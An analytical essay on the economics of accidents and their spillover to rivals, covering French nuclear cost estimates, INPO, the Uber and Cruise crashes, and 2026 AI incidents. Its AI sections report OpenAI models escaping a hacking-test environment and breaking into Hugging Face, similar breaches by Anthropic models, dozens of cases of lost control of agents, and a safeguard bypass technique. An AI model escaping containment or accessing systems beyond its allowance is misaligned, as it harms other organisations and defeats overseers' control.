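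A better justification is that large disasters overwhelm the people who have to deal with them. In *Risikoaversion*, a review for the same office and the Swiss natural hazards platform, Bohnenblust, Holthausen and Merz (2008) explain that emergency services have plans and practice for small events, but large ones are harder to manage and more often cause indirect damage, such as lost production across an industry. This justification could apply to an earthquake as much as to a reactor accident.

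They write the weighted risk as

R = Σ w × A × φ(A)

where w is the probability of an event, A is the damage it does and φ(A) is the aversion factor for damage of that size. Although safety planners already used such factors, Bohnenblust and his co-authors found that nobody had examined the problem in depth. They concluded that φ should be larger when the analysis leaves out more of the indirect damage. No single function can therefore be right for every hazard, although a rough one for a particular hazard and type of damage may be practical.

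Some regulators apply a similar preference less openly, by drawing a line on a chart of frequency against damage and accepting only the risks below it. If accidents with ten times the damage must be ten times rarer, the line gives large accidents no extra weight. If they must be a hundred times rarer, the preference for avoiding large accidents is strong, even though no weighting factor appears in any calculation. Bohnenblust and colleagues also looked for signs of aversion in Swiss rules on tunnels, floods and earthquakes, and found no measurable effect.

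The engineers Faber, Schubert and colleagues argue that analysts should model follow-up consequences explicitly instead of using an aversion factor. This seems right if the factor only stands in for missing losses, since an analyst who adds those losses and keeps the factor counts them twice. The case for a factor is mainly practical. Carefully modelling the follow-up consequences of 22 hazards would take years, and a hazard might look worse only because someone had studied it more thoroughly. A regulator could reasonably use factors for a first ranking and model the consequences explicitly before making an expensive decision.

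### What the French estimates include

In 2005, the French nuclear safety authority asked the country's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, to examine a tool that the electricity company EDF had proposed for ranking safety improvements. The tool's index was

S × dp / c

where S is the cost of an accident, dp is how much the improvement reduces the accident's probability, and c is the cost of the improvement. To use the index, someone had to estimate S.

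According to IRSN (2014), nuclear engineers usually work in three stages. They estimate the chance that the core melts, then the chance and size of a release, then the effects on health and land. An analysis that stops there puts the cost at zero when no radioactivity escapes, so IRSN added losses that can occur without contamination. Its estimates distinguish between a "severe" accident, in which the release is more or less controlled, and a "major" one, in which it is massive.

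| Cost in billions of euros | Severe accident | Major accident |
|---|---|---|
| On the site | 10 | 15 |
| Contaminated territories | 11 | 110 |
| Health, evacuation and other radiological costs | 9 | 54 |
| Image costs | 50 | 180 |
| Effects on electricity production | 44 | 88 |
| Total, rounded | 120 | 450 |

*Image costs* are losses caused by people avoiding a product or place because of fears that may be unfounded. They include lower demand for uncontaminated French food, fewer tourists, and lower exports of other goods. In February 2013, Mediapart's *Watchdog warns major nuclear accident would cost France 430 bln euros* reported an earlier version of these figures, with image costs of about €160 billion.

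IRSN based the food estimate on earlier scares, such as mad cow disease. It found that exports typically fall by more than 40% as soon as the first contamination becomes known, and take two or three years to recover. But Japan's food exports in the first nine months of 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident, were only 7% lower than in the same months of 2010. If France's exports fell as little as Japan's, the €60 billion estimate for food after a major accident could be much too high.

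IRSN also roughly doubles each initial loss to include its effects on other businesses. A hotel with fewer guests sends less work to the laundry, and the hotel's staff have less to spend. These effects are real in the short run, but laundries can find other customers and workers can find other jobs. IRSN acknowledges that its estimates leave out new activities that might make up for the losses in the long run. It also counts costs from France's point of view, so a tourist who goes to Italy instead counts as a full loss, even though Italy gains.

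The electricity estimate depends on a guess about the political response to an accident. IRSN considered two extremes, in which France does almost nothing or closes its reactors as fast as possible, and chose a middle scenario in which the authorities take ten years off the reactors' planned life after a major accident. The cost falls from €116 billion for an accident in 2010 to zero for one in 2040, because older reactors have fewer years left to lose, and the average is €88 billion. For a severe accident, IRSN had no comparably simple scenario, so it halved that average.

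These could be the first branches of an event tree, but IRSN doesn't give their probabilities. For example, if doing nothing and the ten-year cut were equally likely, and doing nothing cost nothing, the expected loss after a major accident would be €44 billion instead of €88 billion.

On these estimates, secondary costs also grow more slowly than direct ones between a severe accident and a major one. Direct costs, roughly the top three rows of the table, rise sixfold, from €30 billion to €179 billion. Image and electricity costs rise less than threefold, from €94 billion to €268 billion. Counting these secondary costs makes preventing a severe accident about four times as valuable and preventing a major one about 2.5 times as valuable. Both therefore deserve more spending, but the increase in value is proportionally larger for the smaller accident. Some of this difference comes from IRSN's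 assumptions, such as the halved electricity cost, so it is weak evidence about how a real country would respond.

IRSN insists on giving a figure for every effect, since leaving one out amounts to valuing it at zero. *Massive radiological releases profoundly differ from controlled releases* (Pascucci-Cahen and Momal, 2012) makes the same argument. This rule helps avoid underestimates, but IRSN concedes in a footnote that a guess can be more than double the true cost, in which case leaving the effect out would be more accurate. In a later chapter, *The Economic Costs of a Nuclear Accident*, Pascucci-Cahen notes that the costs to include depend on the purpose of the study. A compensation plan, for instance, may need figures that a comparison of safety measures does not.

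IRSN's figures are also difficult to use in a safety decision because they are meant to be medians, while the value of a safety measure depends on the average cost, which is higher than the median if a few accidents are extremely expensive. IRSN suggests that the cost of a major accident could range from €200 billion to €1,000 billion because of differences in the size of the release alone.

Even costs this large don't justify unlimited spending on safety. Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a major accident. If the accident would cost €450 billion, the expected loss is €4.5 million a year. A measure that halves the chance is worth €2.25 million a year, compared with about €0.9 million if the regulator leaves out image and electricity costs.

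### Who should pay for the harm to rivals?

A company may have little reason to prevent secondary costs that fall on its competitors. Suppose the accident in the opening example happens to one of ten similar companies. That company pays for the $1 billion of direct harm, and all ten share the $10 billion of secondary costs equally. Halving the frequency of the accident is worth $1 million a year to that company and $0.5 million a year to each of the other nine. If a measure that does this costs $3 million a year, the company won't buy it, although the industry would gain a net $2.5 million a year.

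One remedy is to make the company compensate its rivals, so that the measure is worth the full $5.5 million to it. But common-law courts are usually reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, and a company that owes $1 billion for the direct harm and $9 billion to its rivals may go bankrupt. Compensation could also go to rivals that don't deserve it. If the accident reveals that three of them have the same dangerous fault, those three should have stopped operating anyway, and the company should not have to pay for their lost business. It would be fairer to compensate only rivals with safe plants.

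A regulator can avoid some of these problems by requiring the measure in advance. The nine rivals could also share its cost. If each paid $250,000 a year and the company paid the remaining $750,000, all ten would be better off. This would cost the careful companies less than waiting for the accident, though it may seem unfair that they should subsidise a careless one.

American nuclear operators chose something similar after the Three Mile Island accident. Within six months, industry leaders formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to a presentation by a former Constellation Energy executive (Wallace, 2011, *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*). INPO, which the operators fund, evaluates plants, trains staff, analyses problems and helps operators fix them.

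Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title became an industry catchphrase, describes the reasoning behind INPO and presents it as a surprisingly successful case of self-regulation. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* explains that the companies were hostages because their leaders believed a disaster at one plant would seriously damage the whole industry. Each company therefore had a reason to care how well its competitors ran their reactors.

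A shared interest isn't enough, because each company would prefer the others to do the expensive work. INPO puts pressure on companies that fall behind by showing the chief executives a ranking of their plants in a closed session at an annual conference. Insurance adds to the pressure. Devanney, in a blog post highly critical of the NRC, says that membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance.

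Devanney also argues that American operators were hostages to each other financially. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, they have to contribute when the damages from an accident exceed the responsible plant's own insurance. So if one company has a large accident, its rivals have to help pay the victims and receive no compensation for their own lost business.

It is hard to tell how much of the later improvement in safety came from INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and the Kemeny Commission, the presidential commission on the accident, had called for many changes. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* sorts its main recommendations by Rees's categories, including greater involvement by managers and learning from experience. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more credit to regulation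 and to anti-nuclear protesters, who had to learn enough engineering to identify the faults of particular plants. All of this happened at about the same time, and no comparable group of American reactors operated outside INPO.

The arrangement may also be hard to copy in industries where customers can tell companies apart. After small chemical accidents, competitors' shares rose slightly on average, so a chemical company may have little to gain from helping a rival avoid one. Nuclear operators had more reason to help each other, since many people saw Three Mile Island as a failure of nuclear power rather than of Metropolitan Edison.

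Companies can also protect a shared reputation by hiding problems instead of fixing them. INPO's closed ranking may encourage executives to be frank with each other, but people who live near the worst plant don't find out that it came last.

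## What have AI incidents set off so far?

American nuclear operators helped each other because they expected the public to blame all of them for one company's accident. It is less clear that AI companies depend on each other in this way. No AI accident has yet killed many people at once, so the evidence comes from smaller incidents. Self-driving cars are a good place to start because they have been on public roads long enough to have serious accidents.

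### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system and was testing it with a safety operator at the wheel. According to Laing, a reporter for The Detroit News, it was probably the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian.

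The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and its members voted unanimously that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. They also found that three shortcomings at Uber had contributed. These findings gave people little reason to distrust other companies' cars. But in one of its six recommendations, the board asked the federal road safety agency to make every company submit a safety plan before testing on public roads, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine.

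Uber stopped its road tests everywhere, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber also reached a private settlement with Herzberg's family. It resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh that December. Two years later, it transferred its self-driving unit to a smaller company, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

That retreat had other causes besides the crash. In April 2019, a year after Herzberg's death, investors agreed to put $1 billion into the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. By the time Uber gave it up, the pandemic had badly hurt the taxi business, and self-driving technology was taking longer than the industry had promised. The cancellations of American reactors after 1979 also followed an accident but had several other causes.

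Rivals suffered little. Toyota paused its tests for a while, but in December 2018 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a commercial taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix, whose metropolitan area includes Tempe.

### What drivers told pollsters

The American Automobile Association (AAA) was already surveying drivers about self-driving cars before the crash, so this is a rare case where attitudes can be compared before and after an AI accident. In early 2017, 78% said they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reports that the figure fell to 63% in December 2017 and rose to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the crash.

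If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely change the result by more than four points, so the ten-point rise was probably real. But it was smaller than the 15-point fall in 2017, so opinion can also change a lot without a fatal crash. The Uber crash didn't necessarily cause the rise, either, because a Tesla driver died in a crash in California in the same month as Herzberg (Insurance Journal, 2018). In a later AAA survey, the share who were afraid was still 71%, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*.

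Experiments can isolate the effect of an error better than surveys can. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a person. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people who read about a mistake in a government service generalised an algorithm's mistake to other algorithms more than an official's mistake to other officials.

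This is a reason to expect AI companies to suffer for each other's failures. However, these participants knew little about the two systems except that both were algorithms. A passenger choosing between two taxi companies knows more about each and can try one.

### The end of Cruise

The clearest test of whether blame spreads came in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

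Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The dispute was over whether Cruise had disclosed the dragging. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate later found that employees had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not told the officials what it showed. Cruise also admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators.

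The company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016.

Very little of that $10 billion is a cost of the collision. General Motors had spent most of it beforehand, and Cruise was already losing about $2 billion a year. Federal and state fines came to just over $2 million. General Motors attributed the closure to the time and money that expansion would take and to growing competition. If Cruise would have failed anyway, the collision may have saved shareholders money, since closing it two years early would avoid about $4 billion in losses at that rate. The collision could have cost them far more than the fines if Cruise would otherwise have succeeded, but nobody knows how likely that was.

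The loss of Cruise's taxis also caused few deaths in the short run, even if the taxis were safer than human drivers. The company's driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles by autumn 2023. About 1.3 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary traffic would have killed about 0.06 people over the same distance. The number of deaths could be larger if the collision delayed a safer technology by years, but Waymo's growth makes that less likely.

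Waymo kept its permits and continued to operate in San Francisco. It met some hostility there, and in February 2024 a crowd set one of its cars on fire. But it reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 150,000 by that October. This looks more like the small chemical accidents after which competitors gained than like Three Mile Island. California could suspend one company's permits without closing the industry, and the complaint that Cruise had withheld information did not apply to Waymo.

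Regulators and owners did more lasting damage to Cruise after its San Francisco collision, which killed no one, than to Uber after its fatal crash in Tempe.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A later incident with no injuries produced a much wider response. The company Hugging Face stores AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent, a program that can carry out a long task with little human direction, had broken into part of its systems. It did not know whose agent this was, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills.

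The direct damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He still asked OpenAI for a full account and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). If OpenAI paid, most of that sum would be a transfer, and the rest of society would lose little.

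The incident had high signal value because many people had thought of an AI system escaping and attacking another company as hypothetical. It also raised the possibility that other companies' tests had the same weakness, which turned out to be true of at least one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, a rival developer, found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during tests. Such discoveries are a secondary benefit if they lead companies to fix their tests before anyone is hurt.

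### What did the pause cost?

OpenAI first responded by restricting its own research. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the incident, it shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not give a figure.

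Some of the cost is ongoing. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so every $1 million spent on computing for that work adds roughly $200,000 for monitoring. Whether this is a loss depends on what the monitoring prevents. If it stops even one serious attack, it may be among the industry's cheaper safety measures.

The break-in was only one reason for the restrictions. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. It then limited work on Astra to more secure systems. Astra had taken no part in the break-in. OpenAI named both the break-in and the concern about Astra as causes of the safety measures it announced on 18 August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the two-week pause as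 a response to the break-in. But OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold in mid-August, and the company did not say how much of that delay was due to each cause.

The same document shows how a company can soften the effect of a restriction. In the week after the new limits on Astra, the computing power OpenAI gave to training models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of the freed computing power to other models, whose share rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

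These figures also make it possible to work out the net loss. Let A be the computing power for Astra-class training before 7 August and B the amount for other models in the same analysis. Then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so A is about 0.34 × B, or a quarter of the total. Total computing power therefore fell by 0.15 × 0.592 × 25%, or about 2%. An analyst who saw only the 59.2% fall would greatly overestimate how much research stopped.

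These data cover one week, come from the company itself, and measure computing power rather than discoveries. An hour of training on an older model may be worth much less to OpenAI than an hour on Astra. But a pause does less good when a company can easily switch to training other models. If the restrictions were meant to slow the development of dangerous abilities, they slowed it less than the fall in Astra training suggests.

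OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 44 days after it admitted responsibility for the break-in. The model came from the company's largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Japan, by contrast, kept nearly all its reactors off for over four years after Fukushima. The AI pause was voluntary and partial, and OpenAI could decide when to end it.

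### Which inquiries did the break-in cause?

The break-in clearly prompted some of the many inquiries that authorities made to OpenAI in the second half of 2026, though perhaps not all of them. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded that OpenAI explain the incident (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation, first reported in Solender and Curi's *Scoop* (2026), and sent OpenAI 16 questions. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he called the company reckless for continuing its tests after it had noticed rogue behaviour, and complained that it had redacted important details from its account. His complaints were largely about how OpenAI had managed the danger and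 what it had disclosed, much like California's case against Cruise.

Other political responses in the same week had several causes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned and accused both companies of putting competition ahead of safety. Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests lawmakers were also reacting to him. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The break-in may have won the bill some support, but a bill from one senator is far from a shutdown, and Congress had repeatedly failed to pass much narrower rules.

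The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic should count as at most a partial effect of the break-in. Walker (2026) wrote about the investigation on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, but it reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The disclosure could have widened the investigation but could not have started it.

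The most serious legal response came from California. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November he sued OpenAI. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public. He wants a judge to order changes in how it works, and he wants it to give up any profits from the practices he describes as risky. In the suit, he calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

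It is too early to put a price on this, as no court has yet ruled on the claims. The suit asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each as a violation, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. An order to give up profits or change how OpenAI trains its models could matter more than either penalty.

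The number 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports to the attorney general of cases in which it lost control of agents during tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These are not 80 confirmed attacks. OpenAI's honest count therefore became evidence against it, which may lead other developers to look less hard for such cases. But hiding them is also risky, since the accusation that Cruise withheld information probably hurt the company more than the collision itself. A regulator who wants frank reports could treat incidents that a company reports promptly more leniently than those it conceals.

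### Rivals and customers

OpenAI complained that California was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI company had identified. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Each description suits the company that gave it, because a firm in trouble benefits if the public sees a fault as common to the industry, while its rivals benefit if the public sees it as one firm's failure. Anthropic's own breaches weaken its position, although it could have had the same fault and fixed it sooner.

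The leading developers also cooperated to some extent and signed a joint letter about pacing their work. Inc. Russia reports that in November OpenAI announced it would give four outside research organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, access to its internal systems. OpenAI can still withhold material on security or intellectual property grounds, so this oversight is weaker than the inspections that nuclear operators accepted from INPO.

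Meanwhile, people kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, up from 800 million a year earlier. The increase doesn't show how many more people might have joined without the break-in, but it rules out a collapse in demand like the one that hit Vacherin. People who ate the cheese risked falling ill, whereas the danger from OpenAI's tests fell mainly on other companies, so someone could think the tests reckless and still see no reason to stop using ChatGPT.

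Businesses that might be targets had more reason to change their behaviour. In October Reuters reported that large American banks were restricting outside AI agents' access to customer accounts and their ability to make payments for customers. These limits affect agents from every developer, so in this case distrust did spread beyond one company. In November Arizona's attorney general said the state had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over suspected intrusions into banks, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*. The investigation may not lead to charges, and the banks' restrictions could be entirely reasonable, since they may prevent thefts.

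### Deaths linked to chatbots

The break-in hurt nobody, but families have blamed chatbots for several deaths. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. In September, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general wrote to the company that recent deaths had "rightly shaken the American public's confidence in OpenAI", according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. Later that month, after speaking with OpenAI's chief executive, Bonta said he was encouraged by its response, as Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports.

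The companies and legislators mostly changed the rules for young users and kept the products available. In October 2025, California passed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with them after similar lawsuits. In November, OpenAI published a blueprint for teenage safety, which it hoped lawmakers would use. Senators had already proposed banning chatbots for minors, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025).

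In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI after two shootings in which the suspects had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that several states then issued a joint subpoena, shortly after the company had filed to sell shares to the public. By November at least eight states were suing over harm to users. These cases began separately from the break-in, so counting them among its consequences would overstate its effects.

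The deaths are also harder to attribute than the death in Tempe. Someone who dies by suicide may have been ill or in distress long before using a chatbot, and a court has to decide whether the conversations made a difference. OpenAI says its models repeatedly encouraged the people in these cases to seek help. With so many users, some will die by suicide in any week whatever the chatbot does, so counting the users who died would not measure the harm. A useful estimate would compare similar people who did and did not use the product, or the same product before and after a safety change.

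If officials respond to the accumulated number of cases, ten deaths in ten separate incidents could eventually lead to much the same lawsuits and laws as ten deaths in one incident. A single incident may still bring the response sooner, along with any safety improvements.

In one case, which involves several deaths at once, British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school, according to TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. The province accuses the company of failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. If that claim succeeds, developers whose chatbots had nothing to do with the shooting may also have to decide when to report users to the police.

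## How would an AI disaster with many deaths spread through society?

A *mass-casualty event*, a single event that kills or injures many people, might provoke a much harsher response than the AI incidents so far, and several people who know the industry well fear that it would. In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Guardian that AI could suffer the fate of the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in New Jersey in 1937. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* quotes him as saying that the airship was "a dead technology from that point on".

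Others compare such a disaster to Chernobyl. Just Security argues that one large disaster involving cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could turn the public against AI and lead to rules that hold back drug discovery and economic growth. It also warns that a slowdown could let China overtake the United States. The Economist's briefing *Accelerate like hell* (2026) reports that the heads of AI companies privately worry about a "Chernobyl moment", in which people link their technology to a deadly or ruinous disaster.

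*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were planning for the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe, with a focus on how to educate members of Congress. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

These people understand AI, but they aren't necessarily experts on how the public responds to disasters. Executives may also benefit from alarming predictions. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that talk of future catastrophe distracts politicians from present harms, such as discrimination, and makes developers look like the only people who can control their products. He points out that nuclear companies, by contrast, always played down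 the risk. This incentive is a reason to discount executives' public statements, but it doesn't easily explain fears they express in private, or Wooldridge's warning.

The Hindenburg is also a weaker precedent than it seems. The fire killed 36 people, about half as many as died when the U.S. Navy airship Akron crashed in 1933, but newsreel cameras filmed it. Britain had already given up on large airships after a crash in 1930. Aeroplanes were improving quickly, and an American airline began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat in 1939. The fire probably hastened the end of passenger airships, but they would have struggled to compete with aeroplanes anyway.

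### Why AI may be harder to abandon

People who gave up airships could take a ship or, soon afterwards, an aeroplane, but many users of AI have no equally good substitute. People also use AI for very different things, so someone who no longer trusts a driverless taxi may still want AI to check a scan for cancer.

The American government learned how hard it is to stop using AI during a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. The company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but, according to The Economist's briefing, he also demanded that the company cooperate for another six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was alarmed at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Fortune,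 2026).

Competition is another obstacle. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks a chief executive who stopped releasing models until they were safe would lose the company's investors and then the job. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels reports that Russell believes the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind want to stop, but only if everyone else does. Governments face a similar problem if they think a rival country will carry on.

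The public may not connect the deaths with AI, or may be used to such harm by then. flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*, a reply to Wooldridge, argues that he treats a constant present problem as a single future disaster. If the reply is right, public reaction to AI harm is already attenuated, as it is for radon. But a lack of reaction to scattered harm is weak evidence of how people would react to a disaster that kills many in one day.

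Dependence on AI doesn't rule out a political backlash, since people can use a chatbot every day and still vote for someone who promises to restrict it. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) describes developers as alarmed by how fast public opinion turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI.

The outcome would depend a great deal on what happened, but the exponent model would give three different disasters the same weight if each killed 1,000 people.

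### A biological attack

In the first disaster, a small group releases a dangerous pathogen after getting advice from an AI model. Doctors would notice the outbreak well before anyone outside the group learned about the AI's advice. After someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people, the FBI took almost seven years to name the man it held responsible.

If the group had used a company's chatbot, the company's records might show what they asked, but if they had used an *open model*, which anyone can download and run, the police would have to find the computer they ran it on. Even with a full record, investigators might not be able to tell how much the AI mattered, because the group could have learned the same things from a library or a trained biologist.

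If investigators concluded that the attack would have failed without AI, the signal value would be very high. According to The Economist's briefing, the British government's AI Security Institute found a technique that got past the safeguards of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, so a regulator would have good reason to suspect every model of similar ability.

People would presumably blame the attackers first, and might then blame the developer for weak safeguards or the government for not requiring better ones. Within hours, a developer could stop its own models from answering questions about dangerous biology, but nobody could delete an open model from every computer that already had a copy.

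Such a restriction would mostly hurt honest users. Medical researchers would have to go back to slower methods, while the next group of attackers could use an open model. If the outbreak became a pandemic, governments might be too busy with hospitals and vaccines to deal with AI for a year or more, and developers could keep building more capable models in the meantime.

### A faulty update

In the second disaster, a company sends new driving software to its whole fleet overnight, and the next day 1,000 people die because cars fail to brake. AI's role would be obvious almost immediately. Engineers could compare cars with and without the update, and the company's records would show who approved it.

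Something similar happened without AI in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in just over an hour, but repairing the computers took days. Most customers stayed with CrowdStrike.

The deaths would make people much angrier, but the signal would still be fairly narrow. It would concern the company's testing and perhaps the practice of updating every car at once. Other makers of driverless cars would have to show that they released updates gradually. Chatbot developers could reasonably say the fault had nothing to do with them. Even other driverless taxi companies might keep their permits, as Waymo did after Cruise's collision.

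A regulator could stop the cars within a day, and passengers would go back to cars with human drivers. Whether this saves lives depends on how safe the fleet was before the update. Suppose the fleet covered 10 billion miles a month with half the death rate of human drivers. If human drivers have 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, 130 people a month would die over that distance with human drivers, compared with 65 with the fleet. A month's pause for checks would lead to 65 more deaths. After about 15 months, the pause would have led to as many deaths as the faulty update.

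The same kind of error in a power grid or water system would be harder to contain. A utility might be able to run its equipment by hand, but only if it had kept enough trained staff. A utility that had dismissed them because the AI worked well would have to leave the faulty system running or cut off its customers.

### An attack on hospitals

In the third disaster, an AI agent breaks into the computers of many hospitals and disables them. Ambulances have to travel further, surgeons postpone operations, and 1,000 patients die who would otherwise have lived. If these hospitals normally had 10,000 deaths over the same weeks, the increase would stand out in the statistics. But doctors could rarely say which patients the attack had killed, since many were already very ill.

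It might also be unclear whose agent caused the disaster. Hugging Face couldn't identify the agent that broke into its systems until OpenAI came forward. A criminal gang would have no reason to come forward, and a government that had lost control of a military agent might deny any involvement.

*The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a similar case in which AI may have caused the deaths of patients in intensive care. In this scenario, much of the public has moved on by the time investigators find the true cause, and some people dispute whether the patients should have been kept alive. This is speculation, but it shows how a disaster can have many victims and little signal value.

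The signal would be far stronger if the agent had escaped from a developer's own tests. Investigators would ask whether other developers isolated their agents any better, and after the events of July 2026 they would have good reason to doubt it. Some of the blame might still go to hospitals that had neglected their security. Hospitals in England were blamed in this way after WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted about a third of the country's hospital trusts in 2017, mostly through computers on which an available update had not been installed.

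This is close to what the industry's planners have in mind. Curi reports that they think the most likely first catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, gave similar examples in November 2026, according to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*.

A developer could switch off the agents on its own computers, but not copies that had spread elsewhere. Lawmakers from both American parties support requiring a "kill switch" for advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. Curi reports that most security specialists think defenders will need AI to stop attacks by rogue AI, so a ban on all advanced models could make hospitals more vulnerable by removing their defenses while the attackers kept their copies.

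### What governments could order

European regulators have the clearest powers. They can inspect general-purpose AI models, block them from the market, and fine their providers 3% of annual revenue (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the fine would be $1.2 billion. If a quarter of that revenue came from Europe, a ban there would cost the company up to $10 billion a year. The ban would also hurt its customers, especially if the remaining products were much worse.

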